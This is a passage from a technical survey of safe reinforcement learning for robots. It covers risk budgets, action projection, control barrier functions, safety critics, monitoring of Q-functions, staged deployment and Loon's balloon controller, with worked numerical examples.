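Masked backups work for the aisle because the rule there depends only on the current state. The robot's choices elsewhere do not change which actions are allowed in the aisle, so the backup can take the maximum separately in each state. This does not work for a limit on total risk, because taking a risk in one state reduces how much risk is allowed in others.

Suppose a delivery route has two crossings. Crossing fast is worth 1.0 and carries a 3% risk of collision, while crossing slowly is worth 0.6 and carries none. The owner accepts a total risk of 4% per trip. Leaving out discounting and the cost of a collision, the options are:

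- Both crossings fast: value 2.0, risk 5.9%.
- One fast and one slow: value 1.6, risk 3%.
- Both crossings slow: value 1.2, no risk.

A rule that checks one action at a time permits a fast crossing at each place, since 3% is below the limit. The backup therefore assigns the route a value of 2.0, although the best fixed plan within the limit earns 1.6. If another route is worth 1.8, the robot wrongly rejects it.

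One solution is to include the risk already taken in the state. After one fast crossing, the robot has 1% of its risk allowance left, so the mask forbids a second one, and masked backups give the correct value of 1.6. The Q-function must then include a value for each level of remaining risk, and the engineer needs good estimates of the risk of each action. The policy-consistent backups of Lu and colleagues can handle arbitrary constraints on the policy, but they require tracking many combinations of choices.

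Kalweit and colleagues use limits over a fixed number of future steps, such as fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. A second learned function predicts how much of the limit each action will use if the robot then follows its current policy, and the mask removes actions that would use too much. The prediction covers only future steps, so at the second crossing it would not include the risk taken at the first unless the state recorded it.

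### Projecting an action onto the safe set

With continuous actions, a filter can change an unsafe action slightly instead of rejecting it. Projection replaces the policy's action π(s) with the nearest one that satisfies every limit:

a* = argmin ½ ‖a − π(s)‖², subject to cᵢ(s, a) ≤ Cᵢ for every i

Each cᵢ predicts a quantity that must stay below its limit Cᵢ, such as a temperature or a joint angle. The filter therefore needs a model of how the action changes that quantity. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, train a network to output the sensitivity g(s) in the approximation c(s, a) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a. If at most one limit matters at a time, a short formula gives the answer:

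a* = π(s) − λ g(s), where λ = max(0, [g(s)·π(s) + c(s) − C] / [g(s)·g(s)])

Suppose a robot is 0.30 metres to the right of its lane's centre and must stay within 0.40 metres of it. The policy outputs a velocity of 0.6 metres per second forwards and 0.8 to the right for the next 0.2 seconds, which would take the robot to 0.46 metres. Here g is 0 for forward speed and 0.2 for sideways speed, so λ = 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The filter lowers the sideways speed by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres per second, from 0.8 to 0.5, and the robot ends the step exactly at the limit. Its forward speed does not change.

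Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions and then trained DDPG with the filter in place. They report that DDPG learned without violations in simulations where an object had to stay away from the edges of its region. The random episodes themselves could end in a violation, so an engineer with a fragile robot would need existing logs or a safe way to collect such data. The method also assumes that one or a few steps are enough to correct the robot's course, so the limits must leave some room for inertia.

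For a policy that maximises Q directly, projection can give a worse action than masking. Suppose a gripper's highest-scoring movement is a fast reach to the right, with a Q-value of 0.9, but it is unsafe. The nearest safe movement is a slower reach to the right that stops short of the object and has a value of 0.2. A reach to the left is also safe and has a value of 0.7. Masking selects the reach to the left, but projection selects the slower reach because it considers only distance from the original action. However, if the Q-function badly overrates another safe action, masking may pick it, whereas projection keeps the robot close to its original action.

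### Control barrier functions

A projection that looks only one step ahead may brake too late. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down as it approaches a limit. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and requires

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0.

The robot may approach the limit at a speed of at most α times the remaining margin, h. If h is the distance to a shelf and α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 0.2 metres away.

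Motors control acceleration more directly than speed, so Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a second-order version. For a joint at angle q with an upper limit q₊, it requires

acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ²/4ζ²)(q₊ − q),

where λ sets how quickly the joint may approach the limit and ζ ≥ 1 makes the approach more cautious. With λ = 4 and ζ = 1, a joint that is 0.3 radians from its limit and moving towards it at 0.5 radians per second must slow down at 0.8 radians per second squared or more. At every control step, a small optimisation program finds the motor command closest to the policy's request that satisfies all the limits on joint angle, speed, torque and self-collision. On a humanoid robot with 19 joints, the whole calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds.

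### Safety critics and recovery policies

Engineers often cannot write down a formula for danger, for example when a robot has to lift one block without toppling its neighbours. A safety critic learns to predict such failures from examples. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine a safety critic with a second policy that takes over when the predicted risk is too high:

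1. The engineers record transitions that include failures, for instance by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle under supervision.
2. The program trains the safety critic and the recovery policy on these recordings.
3. At each decision, the task policy proposes an action and the critic estimates its risk.
4. If the risk exceeds a threshold ε_risk, the robot carries out the recovery policy's action instead.
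5. Both policies and the critic continue to learn while the robot practises.

The critic learns the discounted probability of a future failure:

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average over possible next states and actions. The backup does not take a maximum over actions, because the critic predicts the risk of failure under the combined policy, including its recoveries. However, the recovery policy selects actions with low predicted risk, so it tends to choose those whose risk the critic underestimates. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train two safety critics and use the higher estimate. Clipped double Q-learning takes the lower of two estimates of reward for the same reason.

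The method was tested on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to use images of 48 by 64 pixels to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The critic first learned from 6,000 recorded transitions, of which 649 contained a failure.

In this trial, γ_risk was 0.55 and ε_risk was 0.05, so even a perfect critic would trigger the recovery policy at most five steps before a certain collision. The predicted risk of that collision is 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, five steps ahead, but only 0.028 six steps ahead. A higher γ_risk gives an earlier warning, but in the simulated mazes, raising it too far made safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

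In three training runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Its task policy was an actor-critic trained with SAC. Its safety critic was a Q-function that ran on the robot and helped choose the robot's actions.

### Which action to learn from

When a filter replaces an action, the program can store the outcome with either the executed action or the proposed one. Suppose the policy proposes driving fast in the aisle and the filter makes the robot drive slowly. If the program stores the executed action, "slow" correctly gets a value of 0.4, but "fast" keeps its old value of 1.0, so the backup still needs a mask. If it stores the proposed action, the value of "fast" falls to 0.4. An unmasked backup then values entering the aisle at 0.36, and the robot takes the detour.

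Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on the action it proposed, even when the robot executed a different one. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded in a simulated task, because the task policy kept proposing unsafe actions without learning their consequences. The safety critic learns from the executed action, since it has to predict the risk of what the robot actually does.

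Relabelled values describe the robot together with its safety filter. If the warehouse later permits fast driving in the aisle, the Q-function still gives fast driving a value of 0.4, so the robot has no reason to prefer it. A program that stored executed actions can update its mask and keep whatever it had learned about fast driving.

Relabelling also leaves "fast" and "slow" tied at 0.4, so the policy may keep proposing the forbidden action. A penalty of 0.1 for each intervention would lower "fast" to 0.3 and break the tie. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that such a penalty improved training in simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor. The paper also compared masking, projection and simple replacement with a safe action. All three prevented violations, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. *I'm Sorry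 Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) instead added a training loss for forbidden actions to DQN. The modified DQN hit the constraints less often during training and reached near-optimal policies sooner than ordinary DQN.

### Filters on real robots

The largest of these hardware trials is the one by Chuang and colleagues, in which a robot hand made 4,800 attempts to move an object to a target position and orientation over 13.3 hours. They trained the task policy with PPO in simulation and then froze it. A second network, the filter, adds a correction δ to each action and earns a reward at every step until the hand drops the object:

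r = 1 / (1 + w‖δ‖²/16)

The weight w discourages large corrections, and engineers can change it on the robot without retraining. With w = 0.5, the setting in the trial, correcting every joint by a fifth of its maximum command lowers the reward for that step from 1 to 0.98. A drop ends all further reward, so intervening when the object starts to slip can increase the total reward despite this penalty.

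One version of the system tracked the object by motion capture and the other used only a camera on the wrist. Both versions attempted the same targets, with and without the filter. In this table, the motion-capture row covers 1,200 goals per condition and each camera row covers 300:

| Input and object | Drops, no filter | Drops, filter | Goals reached, no filter | Goals reached, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
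| Motion capture, all four objects | 16 | 4 | 1,142 | 1,098 |
| Camera, lightbulb | 3 | 0 | 284 | 278 |
| Camera, rubber duck | 12 | 2 | 264 | 233 |
| Camera, knife | 22 | 4 | 163 | 146 |
| Camera, wineglass | 51 | 40 | 151 | 143 |

With motion capture, the hand avoided 12 drops but missed 44 more goals, or nearly four for each drop avoided. That tradeoff makes sense for a fragile object such as a wineglass, but not for one that a fall won't damage. The filter does not take the goal as an input, so it cannot detect when a correction interferes with the task.

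Chuang and colleagues compared their filter with two filters based on a safety critic, but only in simulation, with the duck. Without a filter, the hand reached 92.1% of goals and had a drop rate of 9.1%. Their own filter lowered the drop rate to 4.5% and still reached 91.3% of goals. A filter that searched for the closest action the safety critic accepted had a similar drop rate, 4.8%, but reached only 82.0% of goals. Switching fully to a fallback policy whenever the critic predicted failure was worse, reaching 79.3% of goals with a drop rate of 8.2%. The simulation may overstate how well the learned correction works, though. With the real duck and motion capture, the filter lowered success from 97% to 87%, a much larger decrease than in simulation.

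Muraccioli and colleagues tested their barrier functions on a Unitree H1 humanoid with a walking policy trained by PPO. The policy alone violated limits 10.04 times per second, and filtering its actions with the barrier functions lowered this to 0.80. Most of the reduction was in torque violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to zero, but a simple cap on torque would have done the same. Joint speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and rose to 1.32 with a second version of the filter.

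The benefit of a barrier function is clearer in their robot-arm trial, in which a Kinova arm started from a pose that its policy had not trained with. Under the policy alone, a joint went past its limit and the arm shut itself down. With the barrier-function filter, every joint stayed within its limits. When the arm started normally, the filter made no measurable difference to its movements.

A filter can also push a robot into states that are unfamiliar to its policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested filters on robot policies that imitate demonstrations. On real robots, the unfiltered policies were in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contained a violation. A filter that keeps the robot on its planned path and brakes when necessary prevented all violations in these tests. A barrier-function filter often moved the robot off the path into unfamiliar states,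 from which the policy had difficulty recovering. In simulation, the path-keeping filter's success rate was 51% higher than the barrier-function filter's. A Q-function would have more extrapolation error off the familiar path, so the type of correction matters as well as its size.

These trials show that filters can reduce violations on real robots, but none of them used a task policy that maximises Q directly. So far, only small examples and simulations have shown harm from unmasked backups.

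### Does a safety critic share the policy's blind spots?

A safety critic often shares its camera images, type of network and some of its data with the policy. If both networks treat a glass as a shadow, the policy will move the arm into the glass and the critic will not block the action.

The surgical-robot trial gives this objection some support. Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was active when a violation occurred. In a simulated block-lifting task, it was active in at least 95% of violations, so the safety critic had usually detected the danger but the recovery failed. On the real robot, it was active in none of the violations, and they concluded that the safety critic's quality was the bottleneck. This shows that the critic failed to detect the danger, but not that the task policy erred on the same images for the same reason.

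With the wrist camera, the robot hand's estimates of the object's position were sometimes far off for the knife and the wineglass, and the filter relied on the same camera. The filter still reduced drops from 22 to 4 with the knife, but only from 51 to 40 with the wineglass, a difference that could be due to chance. A filter can evidently compensate for some errors in vision even when it relies on the same camera, perhaps by making the grip more cautious in general.

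Greedy search makes a safety critic's mistakes more dangerous. Suppose 10 of 64 candidate actions are unsafe and the critic misclassifies each as safe with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. At least one unsafe action will then pass the critic in 18% of decisions. If unsafe actions are also the fastest and have the highest Q-values, the greedy policy will choose an unsafe action in all of those decisions.

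Supporters of model-based filters reply that a barrier function or a formal check does not learn what is safe from examples, so it need not repeat the policy's mistakes. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a strict guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real robot and its surroundings might do that matters for safety, including disturbances and measurement errors. The robot must also start in a state from which the filter can verify a safe action, and each verified action must lead to another such state.

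Muraccioli and colleagues calculate that if model errors change a joint's acceleration by at most δ, the joint can eventually exceed its speed limit by up to δ/λ. With δ = 0.2 radians per second squared and λ = 4 per second, the excess is at most 0.05 radians per second. The bound only helps if the engineer knows δ. The mass in the official model of their humanoid differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kg, and the model still didn't match the robot perfectly after they corrected it. The filter allowed no violations in simulation but 0.80 per second on hardware.

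They also used the same model to train the policy and to run the filter, so a model-based filter can miss the same problems as the policy, too. Their filter partly compensates by estimating unexplained forces from the robot's movements, which gives it information the simulator lacked.

The guarantee also requires the optimisation program to have a solution. On simulated uneven ground, the limits sometimes conflicted and no command could satisfy them all. This happened at a rate of about 5% with one version of the filter and 11% with the other. The robot then had to damp its joints or use the policy's own command with capped torque.

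A safety filter's guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers specify as constraints. In a simulated test at high speed, both versions of the filter prevented all joint-limit violations and self-collisions, but the constraints did not include falling, and every run ended in a fall after a median of about three seconds.

A third kind of filter simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and checks whether the robot stays safe for a fixed number of steps. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes both this filter and a learned one that estimates danger using a value function. The learned filter significantly reduced violations during training, despite having no formal guarantee. The simulation-based filter can catch dangers that a value function misses, but any errors in the simulator affect its safety check.

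A safety check that uses separate sensors offers more protection than a second network that reads the same input as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes an unsafe action in 1% of decisions. A filter that misses 5% of these lets through unsafe actions in 0.05% of decisions. If most of the unsafe proposals come from misread images and the filter reads the same images, it might miss 60% of them, which raises the rate to 0.6%. A laser scanner that stops the robot when anything is too close does not depend on those images.

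### Standards and law

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots in workplaces. It sets reliability requirements for safety functions, such as emergency stops and the speed or position limits that protect people. A high success rate in trials does not show that a learned policy meets these requirements, so engineers normally implement safety functions in separate, certified controls.

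The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep the machines within their defined task and movement space. People must also be able to correct these machines at all times to keep them safe. If a safety component uses self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. A safety critic that kept learning on the robot and served as its protection against injury would probably need this assessment, but a fixed speed limit would not need it on those grounds.

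## Tests of a Q-function before and during deployment

A safety filter limits the harm from a wrong Q-value but does not correct the value. Before releasing a policy, engineers therefore need evidence that it will work on the real robot, and after release they need a warning if its Q-values become unreliable. The training error and the return in the simulator are always available, but neither is good evidence of real performance.

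### Training error and simulated return

The training error measures how far the Q-values are from their backup targets. The targets come largely from the same network, so an error that affects both mostly cancels out. If γ = 0.99 and every Q-value is 10 too high, the targets are 9.9 too high and the training error is only 0.1. If the Q-values were off by 0.1, but too high at one step and too low at the next, the training error would be about 0.2. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that a lower training error across all states and actions does not guarantee a more accurate value for any of them.

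A Q-function's values don't strictly have to be accurate, since one that is 10 too high everywhere still ranks the actions correctly. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) measured the same kind of error on recorded real grasps for 15 grasping networks. The error's rank correlation with success on real arms was 0.48, where 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means they are reversed and around 0 means they are unrelated. Taken at face value, this means that networks with larger errors tended to grasp better. In simulation, the correlation was negative, as expected.

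A high simulated return can mislead too, as with the QT-Opt policy that fell from 99% success in simulation to 21% on real arms. Some simulators predict real performance much better. *Physical AI* reports a correlation of 0.92 between success in visually matched simulated scenes and real success across six versions of a robot policy. But engineers can only know their simulator is this good by comparing its results with the robot's.

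### Separating successful actions from doomed ones

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected with other policies to estimate how well a policy would perform. Irpan and colleagues used it to choose among trained networks without running each one on a robot. Their method applies to tasks that end in success or failure. They call an action feasible if some policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if none could. A useful Q-function should give feasible actions higher values than catastrophic ones.

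Recordings do not label actions in this way. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible, but a failed attempt may contain 19 feasible actions and one catastrophic one, or only feasible actions and bad luck. Irpan and colleagues therefore leave the actions in failed attempts unlabelled, and compare the successful attempts with all attempts:

SoftOPC = average Q-value in successful attempts − average Q-value in all attempts

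Suppose 40% of the attempts succeeded, with an average Q-value of 0.7 in the successes and 0.4 in the failures. The average over all attempts is 0.52, so the score is 0.7 − 0.52 = 0.18. A network that outputs 0.9 for everything scores 0. A variant called OPC counts the Q-values above a threshold chosen separately for each network, so it also works for networks whose values differ in scale.

The score is based on a lower bound on a policy's success rate. If a policy chooses a catastrophic action in a fraction ε of its decisions, and a feasible action fails by chance with probability at most c, its success rate over T steps is at least 1 − T(ε + c). For a 20-step grasp with c = 0, this bound is 80% when ε = 0.01 and zero when ε = 0.05. The recordings come from states that other policies visited, so the program cannot measure ε exactly. The score can therefore rank networks but does not estimate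 their success rates.

For the hardware test, seven arms made 714 grasp attempts with each of the 15 networks, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. The scores came from 4,000 recorded attempts with different objects. SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success, and OPC 0.87. Another measure, based on how much worse the network rates the recorded actions than its own choices, had reached about 0.8 in simulation but only 0.50 on the real arms. These are six of the 15 networks:

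| Network | SoftOPC | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily randomised simulator | 0.040 | 35% |
| Plain simulator | 0.056 | 17% |
| RCAN with dropout | 0.112 | 51% |
| RCAN | 0.113 | 66% |
| RCAN and 5,000 real grasps | 0.159 | 91% |
| RCAN and 3,000 real grasps | 0.166 | 88% |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network. Picking the network with the highest score would have lost only about two percentage points compared with the best network. Small differences in score mean little, though, as the two networks that scored 0.112 and 0.113 show.

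All eight networks that had trained on real grasps had higher SoftOPC scores and grasped better than the seven that had not. That split alone would produce a high correlation. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), which tests imitation policies, addresses a similar problem by recalculating the correlation among policies with the same training budget. Recalculating the SoftOPC correlation within each group, using the published scores, gives about 0.86 for the seven networks without real data and 0.93 for the eight with it. The score therefore also distinguished between fairly similar networks.

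The method assumes one reward at the end of each attempt and recordings that cover a wide range of situations. SoftOPC still reached a correlation of 0.94 on poor simulated data, in which only 1% of grasps succeeded. It handled randomness less well. In a simple decision tree, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.18 when random actions replaced the policy's choice 60% of the time.

A more serious limitation for greedy policies is that the score uses only recorded actions, so it cannot detect extrapolation error in the values of untried actions.

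### Estimating the success rate itself

Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, estimate a policy's return with a method called fitted Q-evaluation. They train a new Q-function for the policy they want to test, and its backup uses the action that this policy π would take next instead of the best one:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The average value of a policy's Q-function in the starting states is an estimate of the policy's return. One test on a real arm that stacked blocks used 250 recorded attempts to evaluate three policies with measured success rates of 33%, 58.5% and 81%. The average relative error was 7.5%, or about six percentage points for the best policy, even though the program that judged success in the recordings was right only 83% of the time. Three evaluators that predict video of the policy at work had errors of 10% to 25%.

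The method failed in simulation when Deng and colleagues added a policy that acted at random and never succeeded. In one set of tasks, the Q-function estimated this policy's value at 0.18 to 0.25, while a trained policy actually earned about 0.20. Errors were five to ten times as large when the only data were recordings of human demonstrations, because these contained few failures.

None of the three policies on the real arm chose actions by maximising a Q-function. A policy that did would probably be harder to evaluate, because it would tend to choose actions whose values its Q-function overestimates, and a second Q-function trained on the same recordings may overestimate them too. Using separate recordings for evaluation would reduce this risk.

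### Calibration and ranking on real logs

A Q-function is calibrated if its predictions match the returns the robot achieves. Engineers can check this with logs from the policy they intend to use:

1. For each decision, note the Q-value of the chosen action and the discounted return that followed.
2. Group the states by predicted value, for example 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7.
3. Compare the average prediction in each group with the average return.

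Discounting can make an accurate Q-value much lower than a policy's success rate. One simulated policy in *RoboFQE* succeeded 43% of the time but had an average return of only 0.029, because its attempts were long and γ was 0.99. A Q-value of 0.03 at the start of an attempt would therefore have been almost exactly right.

A log records only the outcome of the action the robot took. To check the Q-function's ranking of actions, the robot must therefore sometimes take the action it ranks second, in states where this is safe. The next table compares two Q-functions for picking up a cube. With γ = 1, a correct Q-value equals the probability of success.

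| Position of cube | Action | Measured success | Q-function A | Q-function B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | Quick grasp | 70% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| In the open | Lower gripper first | 60% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Against a wall | Quick grasp | 30% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Against a wall | Lower gripper first | 50% | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Q-function A is badly calibrated, with every value 0.25 too high, but it always ranks the better action first. If both positions are equally common, its greedy policy succeeds 60% of the time. Q-function B ranks the worse action first in both positions, and its greedy policy succeeds 45% of the time. B's predictions still match its logged results exactly, with 60% success where it predicts 0.60 and 30% where it predicts 0.30. All its errors are in the values of actions the policy never takes, so ordinary operation would not reveal them.

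Checking the Q-function's ranking of actions takes many trials. To distinguish a 30% success rate from a 50% one with 80% probability, the robot needs about 90 attempts with each action. To distinguish 60% from 70%, it needs about 350. It makes sense to start with the choices where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

Ranking is enough for choosing actions, and *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that choosing between models often does not require exact values either. Calibration matters when a decision depends on whether a value crosses a threshold. Suppose the robot should ask for help whenever its chance of success is below 60%. Against the wall, Q-function A predicts 0.75 but the robot succeeds only 50% of the time, so it will carry on when it should ask for help. An engineer can correct A by subtracting 0.25, but correcting B requires new data.

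A method for evaluating whole policies can rank them correctly and still misestimate their success rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that tests in simulated video ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved.

### Signs of trouble while the robot is running

During normal operation, the robot doesn't try the actions it rejects, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error. One is disagreement among Q-networks trained from different random initial weights. They should learn similar values where data are plentiful but may differ elsewhere. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) treats high variance among Q-functions as evidence of an unfamiliar environment, and trains the networks to disagree on unfamiliar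 input. *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the normal amount of disagreement depends on the task, so each robot needs its own alarm threshold.

An anomaly score compares the robot's current input with its training data and need not involve the Q-function. For example, the score can be the prediction error of a network trained to predict the next state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several accurately detected corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect. Robots often face both of these problems, and a delayed camera image can look normal.

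Falling value estimates are a third sign. If the Q-values are correct, the value of an action equals, on average, the reward plus γ times the highest value in the next state. A repeated shortfall means that the attempt is going worse than predicted. A cumulative-sum detector, one of the eight that Mittag and colleagues tested, could add up these shortfalls:

g ← max(0, g + e − k)

Here e is the latest shortfall and k is a small allowance for noise. With k = 0.02 and a shortfall of 0.08 at every step, g rises by 0.06 each time and passes an alarm threshold of 0.2 on the fourth step. After a single shortfall of 0.08, g returns to zero within three steps. The detector can miss a sudden failure because it needs several bad steps to raise an alarm.

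### GUARD: steering instead of an alarm

*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement and anomaly scores to correct a robot's movements. An imitation policy generates each action, and five Q-functions adjust it towards a higher value. The reward combines task success with a penalty for unfamiliar states, so the Q-functions learn which actions will lead to unfamiliar states later. The program uses the average of the five values minus half their standard deviation. For example, values of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 give 0.79, while values of 0.40, 0.76, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 have the same average but give 0.69.

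Gupta and colleagues trained the system entirely in simulation and tested it on a real robot hand with a screwdriver, with 20 trials per method:

| Task | Success without GUARD | Success with GUARD | Drops without GUARD | Drops with GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rotating | 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Turn upright, palm down | 70% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Turn upright, palm up | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

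The higher success rate at rotation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two differences in success could be. With the palm up, the real screwdriver often rotated in a way that rarely happened in the simulator. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Q-function therefore could not anticipate or correct this movement.

In a further test as a failure detector on a simulated door-opening task, GUARD's signal separated failed attempts from successful ones better than the alternatives did. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

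### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

Disagreement between networks does not reveal extrapolation error if they all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose that in the recordings, value rises by 0.1 for each centimetre the gripper moves right, up to 3 cm. Five networks may all extend this trend to 6 cm, where the gripper would hit the side of the bin. They would then agree closely on a value that is far too high.

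Networks that share data or an image encoder are especially likely to make the same mistake. Similarly, a safety critic can fail in the same situations as the policy. Training all the networks towards a shared target, as GUARD does in its later phase, also makes their values more alike. Low disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a value is right, and a monitor should include at least one signal that does not depend on the Q-networks.

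### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of failed attempts that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful attempts that do. Many recent detectors set their threshold with conformal prediction. The engineer records the highest failure score in each of a set of successful attempts, then chooses a threshold that only a small fraction of new successes should exceed. *SAFE* (2025) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) use this method to cap the false-alarm rate at a chosen level. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

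These false-alarm levels are design targets, and the rates on a working robot can differ. The levels assume that new successful attempts resemble the old ones, which may not hold if the lighting changes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) calls its level approximate because it omits a correction for small samples. A cap on false alarms does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

Small samples make the threshold uncertain. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) aims for 5% false alarms by setting the threshold at the highest score in 19 successful attempts. A 20th successful attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19, so the false-alarm rate averages 5% across many such sets. But for any one set of 19, the probability that the true rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

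Detection rates from different trials are hard to compare because the trials count detections differently. The surgical-robot trial, with 320 failed and 80 successful test attempts, counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold when the failure begins or afterward. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any time in an attempt that eventually fails, so an early alarm for an unrelated reason also counts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reduces accidental alarms by requiring the score to stay above the threshold for three consecutive camera frames.

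The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the robot fails in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the detector raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones. If the robot fails in only 10, the detector raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so operators may start to ignore the alarms. As a policy improves, its monitor needs a lower false-alarm rate to remain useful.

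### A staged release

*Physical AI* ranks tests by how much physical evidence they provide and concludes that results from recorded data need confirmation in tests where the policy's own actions have consequences. A cautious release could follow the same order:

1. **Replayed logs.** The network processes recorded images on the robot's own computer. Engineers check its calibration, its computing time and whether its actions stay steady.
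2. **Commands computed but not executed.** A person or an older controller drives the robot while the new policy's commands go only to a log. This tests live cameras and timing, and shows where the policy would have acted differently. It cannot show how the policy copes with its own mistakes, because the other controller determines which states the robot reaches.
3. **Limited speed.** The policy drives with low caps on speed and force, and a person can stop the robot at any time.
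4. **Full operation.** Engineers raise the caps in steps and keep the monitor running.

Results at low speed may not hold at higher speeds, because a faster robot travels further during the same delay. A speed cap that was absent during training can also make a good policy look worse than it is.

Engineers can decide how many attempts each stage needs by stating the highest failure rate they would accept. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

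n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p

| Failure rate below | Attempts with no failures | Attempts with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At two minutes per attempt, 299 attempts take about ten hours and 2,995 take about 100 hours. The engineers must decide in advance how many failures they will allow, because extending a test after each failure until the results are acceptable would invalidate the confidence level.

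A good policy can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A policy that passes may still have a failure rate just under 1%, which would mean almost ten failures a day for a robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day.

The result applies only to the conditions of the test. Retraining the network, moving the camera or raising the speed limit means counting attempts from zero again, because the earlier attempts were made with a different system.

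## Q-functions in long-running field use

A robot that works for months will encounter weather, objects and faults that no test included. Two projects have published detailed accounts of learned Q-functions that controlled machines outside a laboratory for that long. Loon, a division of Alphabet, steered balloons through the stratosphere, and Google and Everyday Robots used a fleet of mobile robots to sort waste in office buildings. Both policies chose actions by maximising Q directly, without an actor.

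### Steering a balloon with three actions

Loon's balloons carried mobile-phone base stations about 20 km above the ground. The goal was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground, which balloon engineers call station-keeping. The balloons had no engine to push them sideways, so they changed altitude until they found a wind that blew in a useful direction. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, Google's open simulator of this task, pumping air into the outer envelope makes the balloon denser, so it sinks, and releasing air makes it rise. Rising uses almost no energy, but sinking drains a battery that the solar panels can recharge only by day.

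*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes the Q-network that Loon used to control its balloons. The network has three actions: rise, sink or do nothing. According to Osprey's independent commentary, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, its input combines wind information, including how uncertain that information is, with a few readings about the balloon itself. The uncertainty matters because a balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been. For every other altitude, it depends on forecasts, which can be wrong.

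The learning method was QR-DQN, a distributional form of Q-learning. For each action, the network estimates several quantiles of the future reward, and their average serves as the Q-value. Suppose five quantiles for rising are 10, 30, 50, 60 and 75, and those for sinking are 40, 42, 44, 45 and 46. The averages are 45 and 43.4, so the greedy policy rises, although the result of sinking is more predictable. Estimating the spread does not by itself make the policy cautious, because the policy compares only the averages. In its simplest form, the training error for each quantile is the asymmetric error from Implicit Q-learning, with |u| in place of u².

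The network was trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight. The simulator added random noise to historical wind records, which amounts to domain randomisation.

### Flights over Peru and the Pacific

Loon already had a good controller, StationSeeker, which engineers had hand-tuned over many years. According to AI Business, the company's first goal was simply to replace it with a learned controller.

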